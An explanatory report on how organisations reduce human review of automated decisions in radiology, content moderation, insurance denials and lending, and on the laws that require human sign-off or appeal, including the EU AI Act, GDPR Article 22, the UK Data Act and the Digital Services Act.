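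Many radiologists were angry. Mohammed Suhail, in San Diego, told Radiology Business that readings by AI alone "would immediately result in patient harm and death". The screening evidence doesn't support such a broad claim. In Córdoba, the software strategy found more cancers than standard reading, even though radiologists didn't read most of the scans. Katz's claim is also too broad, because that trial covered only breast screening and radiologists read many other kinds of scan.

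Jack Brunner, the head of radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, questioned how much replacing radiology staff with AI would save. AuntMinnie's *Radiology chief fires back over claim AI could replace radiologists* reports that these staff account for less than 1% of the system's $9.2 billion budget. Replacing all of them would therefore save less than $92 million a year, before paying for the software, and the system expects a $1.2 billion deficit within four years. Brunner is right that this wouldn't rescue the system's finances, but a saving of that size is still enough to interest a hospital chief.

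Software that only assists radiologists may save little or nothing. "I have to make more decisions every single day because of the AI," says one doctor, citing false alarms, in Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026). In a 2024 American College of Radiology survey, 70% of radiologists viewed AI tools positively, but only 46% said the tools' accuracy met their expectations. A hospital that keeps a radiologist on every scan pays for both the radiologist and the software, which makes it tempting to let some scans through without a radiologist reading them.

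### TikTok's London moderators

On 22 August 2025, TikTok told its trust and safety staff in London that they faced redundancy. The plan put more than 400 jobs at risk. Staff were due to vote seven days later on forming a union, according to Foxglove's *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London* (2025).

TikTok described the cuts as part of a global reorganisation that would concentrate the work in fewer places and use more AI. In a letter to a parliamentary committee that November, it said the changes would make moderation faster and more effective. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, replied that TikTok had presented no credible data to support this, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025). TikTok said her criticism didn't accurately reflect the facts and pointed to its published removal figures, which don't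 show how the cuts would affect moderation.

In December 2025, two moderators began legal action, claiming that TikTok had made the cuts to stop the union. Foxglove, a campaign group supporting them, points out that TikTok had announced more than 500 new UK jobs in June, and had assumed in internal documents from May that human moderation in London would continue until at least the end of 2025. The timing is suspicious, but TikTok was also cutting safety staff elsewhere, including in Berlin, which fits its own explanation. Both motives could have played a part.

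Layoffs don't always reduce human review. In its letter, TikTok said it would also rely on "third parties", and one London moderator, Julio Miguel Franco, accused the company of moving the jobs to countries where it could pay people less. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Dan Israel, 2026) reports that both companies are moving some of the work elsewhere as well as turning to AI. If a contractor abroad checks the same posts, the share of posts that people review stays the same, though the catch rate may change.

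The cuts have continued. According to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026), TikTok began offering redundancy terms there in August 2026. About 300 workers would leave overall, even after the company created 320 new posts.

### Why review is hard to restore

A company that has disbanded its review team can't simply call people back the way YouTube did in 2020. It needs new reviewers and someone to train them. Workplace Journal's *TikTok hit with second lawsuit over union member redundancies* (2026) reports that the four other former TikTok employees in London who brought a second case against the company used to train outsourced moderators and check their work. A platform that loses the people who do this job will find it harder to notice and fix worsening moderation.

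Many reviewers work for contractors, so a platform can lose them by letting a contract end. In 2025 the Canadian firm Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona who moderated content for Meta, citing the end of its contract with Meta. The main unions agreed to the terms, but a smaller one sued both companies, alleging that the layoffs were retaliation against workers for exercising their rights. In September 2026 the smaller union asked a court to cancel the layoffs, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). Even if it wins, many of the moderators will probably have found other work.

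A decision to disband a review team should account for the cost of rebuilding it. Suppose a platform's review team costs $6 million a year and now prevents only $5 million of losses, so that closing it appears to save $1 million a year. If the software has a one-in-ten chance each year of starting to fail badly, and the extra errors would cost $20 million while the platform rebuilds its team, the expected loss is $2 million a year. That exceeds the saving, so the platform should keep the team, or at least enough experienced people to train a new one quickly. Closing the team can still look worthwhile, because the saving appears in next year's budget and the loss doesn't happen in nine years out of ten.

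### Do reviewers lose their skills?

The best-known evidence that people lose skills after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to help spot growths. The doctors still did some procedures without the software, and the researchers compared these with procedures from the three months before the centres introduced it.

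*Augmentation or erosion* reports that doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software was introduced. Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. That is six fewer patients in every 100 (95% confidence interval about two to ten). Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that doctors had come to rely on the software too much, according to Fortune (2025).

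The study wasn't randomised and covered only a few months in one country. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find, for instance because the mix of patients had changed.

A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. It measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm, so the rates in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

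| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | Without it, after getting used to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain in the last column almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the trial doesn't rule out a fall to about 23%, which would be a meaningful loss of skill. The Polish finding is best read as an early warning, and the Norwegian trial has weakened it.

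Neither study tested people who had stopped doing the work altogether. The doctors still performed every colonoscopy themselves, whereas a loan officer whose bank automates approvals may not assess an ordinary application for years. New staff may be a bigger problem than experienced ones, because they would never have learned the skill.

### What people gain from less review

Automation can make decisions faster, which can matter a great deal to the person waiting, such as a borrower who needs money for an urgent car repair.

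Software can also treat similar cases more consistently than people do. Two loan officers may disagree about the same application, and one of them may be tired or prejudiced. Consistency is an advantage when the rule is good, but a bad rule gives everyone the same wrong answer, as happened to people whose income Robodebt averaged over the year.

In content moderation, the case for automation is strongest for the most disturbing material. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, says she saw terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape and self-harm, among other things (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). Sparing people this work would be worthwhile even if the software were no more accurate. TikTok says AI tools cut its moderators' exposure to graphic content by 76% in a year, according to TechRepublic's *Sacked TikTok UK Staff Launch Legal Action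 Over Union Vote Timing*. But if that figure covers only TikTok's own employees, moving the work to contractors would also reduce the exposure it measures.

Specialists can spend the time they save on harder cases. Nicholas Galante, a radiologist in Texas, expects to have more time for difficult scans and for talking to patients and other doctors (Hall, 2026, *Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists*). But these benefits require a hospital to keep the paid radiologist hours that Katz's savings depend on cutting. A hospital that promises both the savings and the extra time should say how many hours it will cut and how many it will keep.

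### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, people often blame the human operator closest to it, even if that operator had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

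One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots reacted wrongly and stalled the plane. They made serious mistakes, but because of the automation they had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over in an emergency with confusing information. Blaming only the pilots would leave those problems in place for other crews.

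Elish's idea also fits reviewers who have to work too fast. Foxglove, giving the moderators' side of a legal dispute, says TikTok's London moderators had to look at thousands of videos a day, sometimes with as little as six seconds to decide on one, while software penalised them for not moving the mouse or using the screen often enough. A moderator who judged 4,000 videos a day and got 1% of them wrong would make 40 mistakes a day. If one of those videos later harmed a child, the platform's records would show who approved it but might not show who set the pace.

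An organisation that wants to save money still has a reason to keep some human review. A reviewer who spends a few seconds on each case costs little, keeps the recorded review share high and can take the blame when something goes wrong. Pressure to cut costs may then lower the catch rate instead of the review share.

Planted test cases can help show whether it is fair to blame a reviewer for missing an error. If reviewers working at the required speed catch only 30% of planted errors, a miss is the usual result of the conditions their managers chose. Holding the reviewer responsible is more reasonable if nearly all the others catch that kind of error.

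## Laws that require a person to decide or sign

A company that wants to review fewer cases can raise its routing threshold unless a law stops it. The most direct laws require a qualified person to make or approve each decision before it takes effect, however good the software is. They usually specify who must act and on which cases, but not how closely that person must look, so the review share can stay at 100% while the catch rate falls.

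### Mammograms in the United States

The U.S. federal mammography law requires a physician with a recognised qualification to interpret mammograms and sign the written report that the facility must prepare. A hospital or clinic can't legally perform mammograms without a certificate, which depends on meeting these standards. The law excludes Department of Veterans Affairs facilities, but a separate law holds them to equivalent standards.

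Only doctors who meet the training requirements in eCFR's *Quality standards*, part of the online edition of federal regulations, can sign. New readers need 60 hours of education in mammography and must usually have read 240 mammograms under supervision within six months. After that they must read at least 960 every two years, or about nine a week. Those who fall short must go back to supervised reading before they can work alone again.

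The minimum of 960 mammograms in two years helps keep readers in practice, but it would also complicate autonomous triage. Suppose a radiologist in a small town reads 2,000 mammograms in that time. If software cleared 63.6% of them, as in the Córdoba trial, she would read only 728 and lose her right to read alone.

These rules set no minimum time per scan, and they don't require physicians to form their own opinion before seeing the software's. A radiologist could glance at a scan for five seconds and still sign the report, so a signature isn't evidence of a careful reading. Facilities must audit their physicians' results, which might eventually expose poor work.

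The law does, though, keep the share of mammograms that people review from falling. A certified facility cannot lawfully leave a mammogram unread, so that share should be 100%.

Mitchell Katz, the New York hospital chief who wants software to read scans first, asked other hospital executives whether they should push to change state regulations, according to *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now*. That change wouldn't be enough for mammograms. Congress wrote the requirement that a physician interpret them into federal law, so neither New York nor the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the standards, can drop it. No equivalent federal law covers chest X-rays. Radiologists still read those because of state licensing rules, payment rules, fear of lawsuits and limits on what software companies may sell.

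### What the FDA lets companies sell

The FDA authorises medical software for a stated use. Its definition of triage software, which FindLaw reproduces, covers products that alert clinicians to urgent scans and specifies that the device "does not remove cases from a reading queue". Such software only changes the order in which people read scans. Software that removed scans from the queue on its own would need a different authorisation.

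These limits apply mainly to manufacturers, because the FDA generally doesn't regulate how doctors practise. They also aren't permanent. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks retinal images for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the result, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. A company with good enough evidence could seek similar permission for chest X-rays, but for mammograms Congress would also have to change the law.

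The main recent attempt to loosen the FDA's rules wouldn't have removed radiologists. In October 2025 the radiology software company Harrison.ai asked the agency to let manufacturers with one authorised product release certain later products without prior FDA review. Hospitals would still have had to make sure users could read the scans unaided, according to the American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026). Many of the college's members worried that checking the software would fall to hospitals, which get no dedicated payment for it.

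On 1 April 2026, the FDA rejected arguments for exempting radiology AI from 510(k) review. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency had found problems with the testing or results of every product it cleared in one category over several years, even though many of the manufacturers had won clearance before.

Another of the FDA's reasons weakens the case for relying on a signature. The agency enforces the physician requirement, but it doesn't assume that physicians will catch the software's errors. The petition argued that radiologists would readily notice changes that made the software less safe. The FDA answered that they often can't know whether the software is right before its output leads to a wrong diagnosis. When software marks a suspicious area on a mammogram, for instance, it may take a biopsy to find out whether the software was right.

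The FDA's parent department had already asked in December 2025 for views on how its regulations affect the use of AI in medical care, without proposing to change the mammography law. The American College of Radiology replied in its *ACR Comment Letter Clinical AI Guidance* that the department should strengthen those regulations.

### Screening rules in Europe

Under a 2013 EU directive on radiation safety, a practitioner must take clinical responsibility for every medical X-ray, which includes evaluating the result. The directive doesn't explicitly require the practitioner to look at every image, so national rules supply the detail. Germany's screening rules, for example, require two doctors to read each mammogram independently.

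The German rule required two readers for every scan in the PRAIM study, but it didn't set how long they had to look. Denmark's Capital Region could use one reader for low-scoring scans.

Vara now has a certificate for autonomous triage, but some of its customers work under national guidelines that forbid the practice, according to The Next Web. Until now the guideline writers had no certified breast screening product of this kind to consider. They may well keep the ban, but a health authority can revise a guideline more easily than Congress can amend a law, so Europe's sign-off rules are more likely to loosen first.

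### Denials of health insurance

American health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has barred software from denying, delaying or changing care based on medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question, must make the decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history.

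California already required a licensed professional to make such denials. The new law mainly adds conditions for the software, which must take account of the individual patient and can't rely only on data about groups.

Other states have followed, with wording that differs in important ways. The last row of the table covers Medicare Advantage health plans, which private insurers run for people on Medicare, the federal programme mainly for those over 65.

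| Rule | In force | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | A licensed professional decides what is medically necessary |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | Software may not make a denial, even in part |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or change care |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | Software may not be the sole basis for a denial |
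| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director reviews each denial and uses independent judgement |
| Medicare Advantage | January 2024 (current version) | A professional with relevant expertise reviews each denial before the insurer issues it |

Nebraska's rule is the easiest to satisfy, because an insurer can argue that software wasn't the sole basis for a denial if a doctor agreed with it. Arizona's is better suited to preventing the bulk sign-off that former employees described at Cigna, because the medical director may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. Even so, an inspector would need to know which files the director opened, and for how long, to tell whether the director had judged each case independently.

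All of these rules protect patients from denials and leave insurers free to automate approvals. In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 50 million requests for advance approval and fully or partly denied 3.2 million, according to the health research organisation KFF. If professionals reviewed every denial and software approved everything else, people would review only 6.4% of requests. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, because a wrongful denial can leave a patient without treatment. But the laws still allow the share of all requests that people review to fall.

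State insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans in which the employer pays workers' medical bills itself, because federal law governs those plans. More than 60% of Americans with employer coverage are in such plans.

The best evidence on whether sign-off prevents wrongful denials predates the current Medicare Advantage rule. Federal inspectors sampled requests for advance approval that 15 large insurers had denied in June 2019, and had doctors re-examine them. Of the sampled requests, 13% met Medicare's coverage rules, even though insurers already had to have a health professional review each denial of this kind. The study can't show how many more requests would have been wrongly denied without that review.

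There is little public evidence of enforcement, partly because most of these laws are new. The federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers in February 2024 that they may use software to help with decisions but can't end a patient's nursing care just because a program predicted a shorter stay. Later that year it proposed more explicit rules on AI, but it left them out of the final regulation in April 2025.

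In two private lawsuits, insurers' promises of human review have given patients a claim they could pursue. In one, patients and families accuse UnitedHealth of using a program called nH Predict to cut off care for people in Medicare Advantage plans. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let those based on the insurance contract continue, because plan documents stated that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The other case, against Cigna, was also allowed to continue, partly for a similar reason.

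### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates a list of "high-risk" uses and AI in some products that already need safety approval. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, reverse its output and stop it. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the right competence, training and authority. This summer the EU softened a broader duty to train staff but kept the requirement for qualified overseers, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

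Article 14 doesn't require a person to examine every case. Suppose a bank's software decides 10,000 loan applications a day while two trained employees watch the refusal rates and can reverse any decision or shut the system down. The bank might comply even though people review almost none of the applications, but this isn't certain. Oversight has to be proportionate to the risk, and regulators haven't yet had to decide how much is enough for a loan.

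Vara already relies on a broad interpretation of the Act. According to The Next Web, it says it meets the Act's demand for human oversight with a system that monitors its software and returns a site to full reading when results go wrong. Under that interpretation, a screening programme could comply with Article 14 even if radiologists did not read most of its scans.

Article 14 requires individual checks for one use, which is identifying people remotely, for example by matching faces from a camera. At least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

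The list of high-risk uses includes judging whether individuals are creditworthy, but that entry excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. A bank's model for lending to individuals is therefore covered, while its model for blocking suspicious payments generally isn't, although both can leave a customer without money. The entry doesn't cover loans to companies, and ordinary content moderation isn't on the list.

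A separate entry covers software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. A European version of Michigan's MiDAS would probably fall under it. Robodebt might not, because its method of dividing a year's income by 26 may be too simple to count as AI.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. A week before then, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Listed systems on the market before the new date are exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

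A bank could therefore buy a scoring system in November 2027 and use it for years without meeting Article 14. But lenders have to update their models as borrowers change, so how long the exemption lasts will depend on which updates regulators treat as substantial. Until the duties apply, nobody can measure whether they change how many cases people review.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

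*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) is the best-known criticism of these laws. Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise that a person keeps discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. He argued that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms, when most of the evidence suggests they can't.

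People can err both by trusting software too much and by overruling it. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and their decisions are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. A rule encouraging people to overrule software more often might help in London but do harm in American courts.

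Green also argues that promising human oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad system. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about the software's errors but allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

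Green finds this reasoning circular. There is no point in giving a judge the score if it can't change the sentence, and if it can, the judge has to recognise when the score is wrong, which people do badly. The court wouldn't trust the software on its own, but it had little evidence that a judge's review would make it trustworthy.

Oversight rules can also shift blame onto the person using the system. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective had made a mistake, but the chief and the vendors were responsible for giving him an unreliable tool. This is much like Elish's "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over.

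### His alternative, and the replies

Green would move the main safeguard to an agency's decision about whether to use the software, an approach he calls institutional oversight. The agency would first have to justify its plan in writing. Some uses would be unacceptable however accurate the software was. Whether other uses were acceptable would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is.

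| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrustworthy software | People decide, unless research shows the software helps them | People decide alone |
| Trustworthy software | Software decides all or most cases | People decide, unless research shows the software helps them |

If people and software are to work together, the agency would have to show by experiment that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing it first on ordinary volunteers, then on the professionals who would use it, and monitoring it after launch. The agency would then publish its case and need approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city council approval for surveillance technology.

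Michigan's unemployment agency shows what the difference could be. Deciding whether a claimant lied or made a mistake takes discretion, and 85% of the findings that MiDAS made alone were wrong. A proper trial would have put MiDAS in the top right of the table, so the agency couldn't have used it. A rule requiring only some human involvement would have allowed the findings that people had some part in, and 44% of those were wrong.

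Green's plan would stop some systems and let others run with hardly any review, so it isn't a way to keep the review share high. He warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse when the decision is simple and the software is reliable.

Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, also worries that human oversight can fail, but proposes regulating reviewers more closely. Organisations would set standards for reviewers' qualifications and performance, assess them regularly and tell people how much of a decision a human made. This is reasonable where better conditions can help reviewers catch more errors, but weaker where the task itself is the problem. Green cites research showing that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

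Other scholars think Green's test is too narrow. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that lawmakers involve people for many reasons besides catching errors, such as respecting the dignity of the person affected or making someone accountable. A doctor who signs a denial can at least be made to explain it in court. But if accountability is the purpose, the doctor needs enough time and authority to be fairly held responsible for the decision.

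Green's evidence also fits some kinds of review better than others. Much of it concerns people second-guessing a prediction, which is difficult if they have little information beyond what the software uses. He acknowledges a study of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who could draw on other information about the family and overrode many of the software's mistakes. An insurance doctor who opens the patient's medical record is in a similar position, but one who sees only the two codes the software uses is not.

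Institutional oversight could fail in some of the same ways. An agency can write a long, reassuring report, and a city council without technical staff may approve it. The council's vote would make a bad system look legitimate, just as a judge's discretion did in *Loomis*. The proposal also covers only governments, whereas private companies make most decisions about loans, payments and posts. A regulator could still apply the proposal's first stage to them, for example by requiring an insurer to prove that its doctors catch wrongful denials before relying on their signatures.

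## Rights to a human after an automated decision

A law can also let software decide and give the person affected a right to ask for a human to review the decision afterwards. This costs an organisation much less than having qualified staff approve each decision, because most people never ask. Staff then review only the cases that people complain about.

### A million refusals

Suppose software refuses a million loan applications in a year, and every applicant can ask for a person to reconsider. If 2% ask, staff review 20,000 refusals. If staff rightly reverse half of those, they correct 10,000 errors. The lender learns nothing about the other 980,000 refusals, which could contain few errors or many.

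| Share of the other 980,000 that are wrong | Errors left uncorrected | Share of all errors corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 980 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,800 | 51% |
| 10% | 98,000 | 9% |
| 50% | 490,000 | 2% |

The lender would see the same 20,000 appeals and 10,000 reversals in every row. The last row assumes that applicants appeal at random. Like YouTube's uploaders, they probably don't, so the true error rate among those who didn't appeal is likely to be below 50%. But an applicant may not know she has a good case. If the lender has mixed up her file with a defaulter's, she may think the refusal was just bad luck.

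An appeal rate of 2% is realistic for online platforms, though patients appeal more often.

| Decisions | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok, removals and restrictions in the EU, late 2023 | 2% | About 60% |
| YouTube, video removals, spring 2020 | 3% | 49% |
| Medicare Advantage, refused requests for advance approval, 2023 | 12% | 82% |

The platform rates come from the companies' own figures. The Medicare Advantage rates come from KFF and include partial successes. Patients have more at stake than most people who post videos, and they often have a doctor to help them, but about 2.8 million of the 3.2 million refusals still went unchallenged.

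In the lending example, if staff used to read every refusal, the share of refusals that a person reviews falls from 100% to 2%. The remaining reviews also happen later, so an applicant who needed the money to repair a car may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate before anyone reads her appeal.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This covers refusing an online loan application, but generally not choosing which shoe advertisement to show someone.

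An organisation may still let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

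Article 22 starts from a ban that would keep a person involved before a decision, but its exceptions let organisations leave that person out if people have a right to complain afterwards. The contract exception is particularly useful to lenders, because a borrower is asking for a contract. Once an exception applies, human review can shrink to the cases where someone asks for it.

The contract exception covers only automated decisions that are necessary for the contract. EU data protection regulators expect an organisation to consider whether it could reach the same goal in a less intrusive way, which may mean having a person decide. In their guidelines, they accept that volume can make automation necessary, as when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job.

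### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. After a bank used such a score to refuse a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to give her details and delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA explained in general terms how its scoring worked but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

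That argument left her with nobody to question. The bank that made the decision couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, said it hadn't made a decision.

On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice also confirmed that Article 22 of the GDPR is a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it.

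The ruling makes it harder for a bank to avoid Article 22 by having an employee copy a score into a refusal letter. But the Court didn't say how heavily a lender must rely on the score for Article 22 to apply. A bank that refuses 99% of low-scoring applicants is probably covered, while one that refuses 60% after looking at their income may not be.

The ruling also does not require a person to check every score. SCHUFA can keep producing scores automatically if one of the exceptions applies, and the Court left the German court to decide whether national law provided one. The ruling probably extends the right to complain more than it raises the share of cases reviewed by people.

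### Uber's dismissed drivers

Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions, so an organisation has a reason to involve an employee in name only. Courts in Amsterdam had to decide whether Uber had done this when it closed the accounts of drivers in the UK and Portugal over alleged fraud. Uber said specialist staff had investigated the cases and made the decisions.

The district court accepted Uber's account in March 2021. The court of appeal rejected it in April 2023, finding that Uber hadn't shown that its staff's involvement was much more than a "purely symbolic act". The appeal court also ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions. That October, the district court held that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties for failing to give two drivers a proper explanation.

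The appeal ruling is one of the clearest examples of a court looking past the record of a human review and treating the review as nominal. Because a log showing that somebody clicked "approve" isn't enough, an organisation that wants to rely on its reviewers may need evidence of what they examined and whether they could have decided differently.

A union and a campaign group supported the drivers, and their case still took more than two years. Few people whose accounts a company closes could pursue such a case alone.

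### Britain removes most of the ban

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025. The Act's rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. For most personal data, an organisation no longer needs to fit one of the three exceptions. It can rely on almost any lawful ground for using the data, including its own legitimate interests. It must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data.

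The change matters most to organisations that couldn't easily use the old exceptions. A company that screens tenants for landlords, for example, may have no contract with the people it screens. It can now argue that it has a legitimate interest in automating the decision and handle objections afterwards.

The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, and lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful. The ICO's test excludes review after a decision takes effect, so a human review prompted by a later complaint doesn't stop the decision from being solely automated.

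The Act removes one reason for organisations to review cases before a decision is made, though it doesn't require them to review fewer. A company that employed reviewers mainly to keep its decisions outside Article 22 can now move some of them to complaints, and it will need fewer of them if few people complain.

### The EU's unfinished revision

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus. The part of the package that postponed duties under the AI Act has passed, but the part that would change the GDPR has not.

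The Commission's version would let software alone make a significant decision "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applied. It would also let an organisation use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, likewise called it a move away from the general ban.

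The new opening matters less than these criticisms suggest, because "only where" and "not unless" allow the same decisions. The change to the contract exception matters more. A bank with 10,000 loan applications a day can already argue that it needs automation. A small lender with 40 a day would struggle to argue that its staff couldn't read them, but the Commission's wording would remove the need for that argument.

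National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have changed their approach at least once.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes loosening Article 22 |
| February 2026 | A Council draft deletes the change |
| June 2026 | A new draft brings part of it back in an explanatory passage, but governments don't adopt the draft |
| October 2026 | The Council agrees its negotiating position |

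The Council of the EU's February draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would have left Article 22 unchanged by deleting the proposed amendments to it. EDRi welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) and urged governments not to reopen the question.

The Council of the EU's June draft, *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026), again described Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, and kept the right to human intervention. But its recital 38 stated that an organisation relying on the contract exception may use software alone even if a person could also decide. If several automated methods work equally well, the organisation should choose the least intrusive, but the recital does not call for comparing them with a human decision.

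Recitals explain a law and can affect how courts interpret it, but they aren't binding like its articles. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary that favoured more reform, complained that much of what remained of the Commission's plan had moved into recitals and regulators' guidance. A recital would still help a lender in a dispute over what "necessary" means.

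A group of governments led by Germany and Poland blocked the June draft, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026). The Council of the EU agreed its position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* lists main changes on personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, but none on automated decisions. The June draft therefore indicates what governments were willing to consider on Article 22, but does not prove what they finally agreed.

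The European Parliament still had no position in late October, and its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). Parliament must adopt a position before it can negotiate with the Council. The existing Article 22 applies until the two agree on a text and it takes effect.

### Complaints to online platforms

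The EU's Digital Services Act lets platforms remove posts automatically, but Article 20 bars them from deciding complaints solely by automated means and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. Users have at least six months to complain free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. Small companies are generally exempt.

Software should therefore decide no complaints alone. Platforms must publish how many complaints they receive, what the complaints are about, how they decide them, the median time they take and how often they reverse a decision. They don't have to publish how long a person spent on each complaint or how often staff disagreed with the software's recommendation. A platform could let a language model draft all the answers and have an employee approve them in batches. Whether that satisfied Article 20 would depend on what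 the employee actually did, as it did in the Uber case.

Reviewers also need information that the software didn't have, or they may repeat its mistake. If software wrongly flags a teacher's history video as hate speech, the teacher needs to be able to tell the reviewer that it was a lesson. In October 2025, the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram were breaking EU rules on complaints because users apparently couldn't add explanations or evidence to their appeals.

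Judging by platforms' own accuracy figures, complaints could miss most errors. Trujillo and colleagues collected the precision figures that platforms reported for their automated moderation in the second half of 2025. Precision is the share of items classed as violations that really were violations. It was 96% for Facebook, 97% for Instagram and 86% for YouTube's moderation of users' content.

YouTube imposed roughly 30 million restrictions on its own initiative outside advertising. If software made all of those decisions and was right 86% of the time, about 4 million were mistakes. At the 2020 appeal rate of 3%, users would have filed about 900,000 appeals. Even if every appeal succeeded, more than three-quarters of the mistakes would have remained.

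This is only a rough illustration, because people review some of those restrictions and the appeal rate may have changed. In its accuracy figures, YouTube also reported that its software found only 0.15% of violations in users' content, which is hard to believe and suggests that it calculated the figure in an unusual way.

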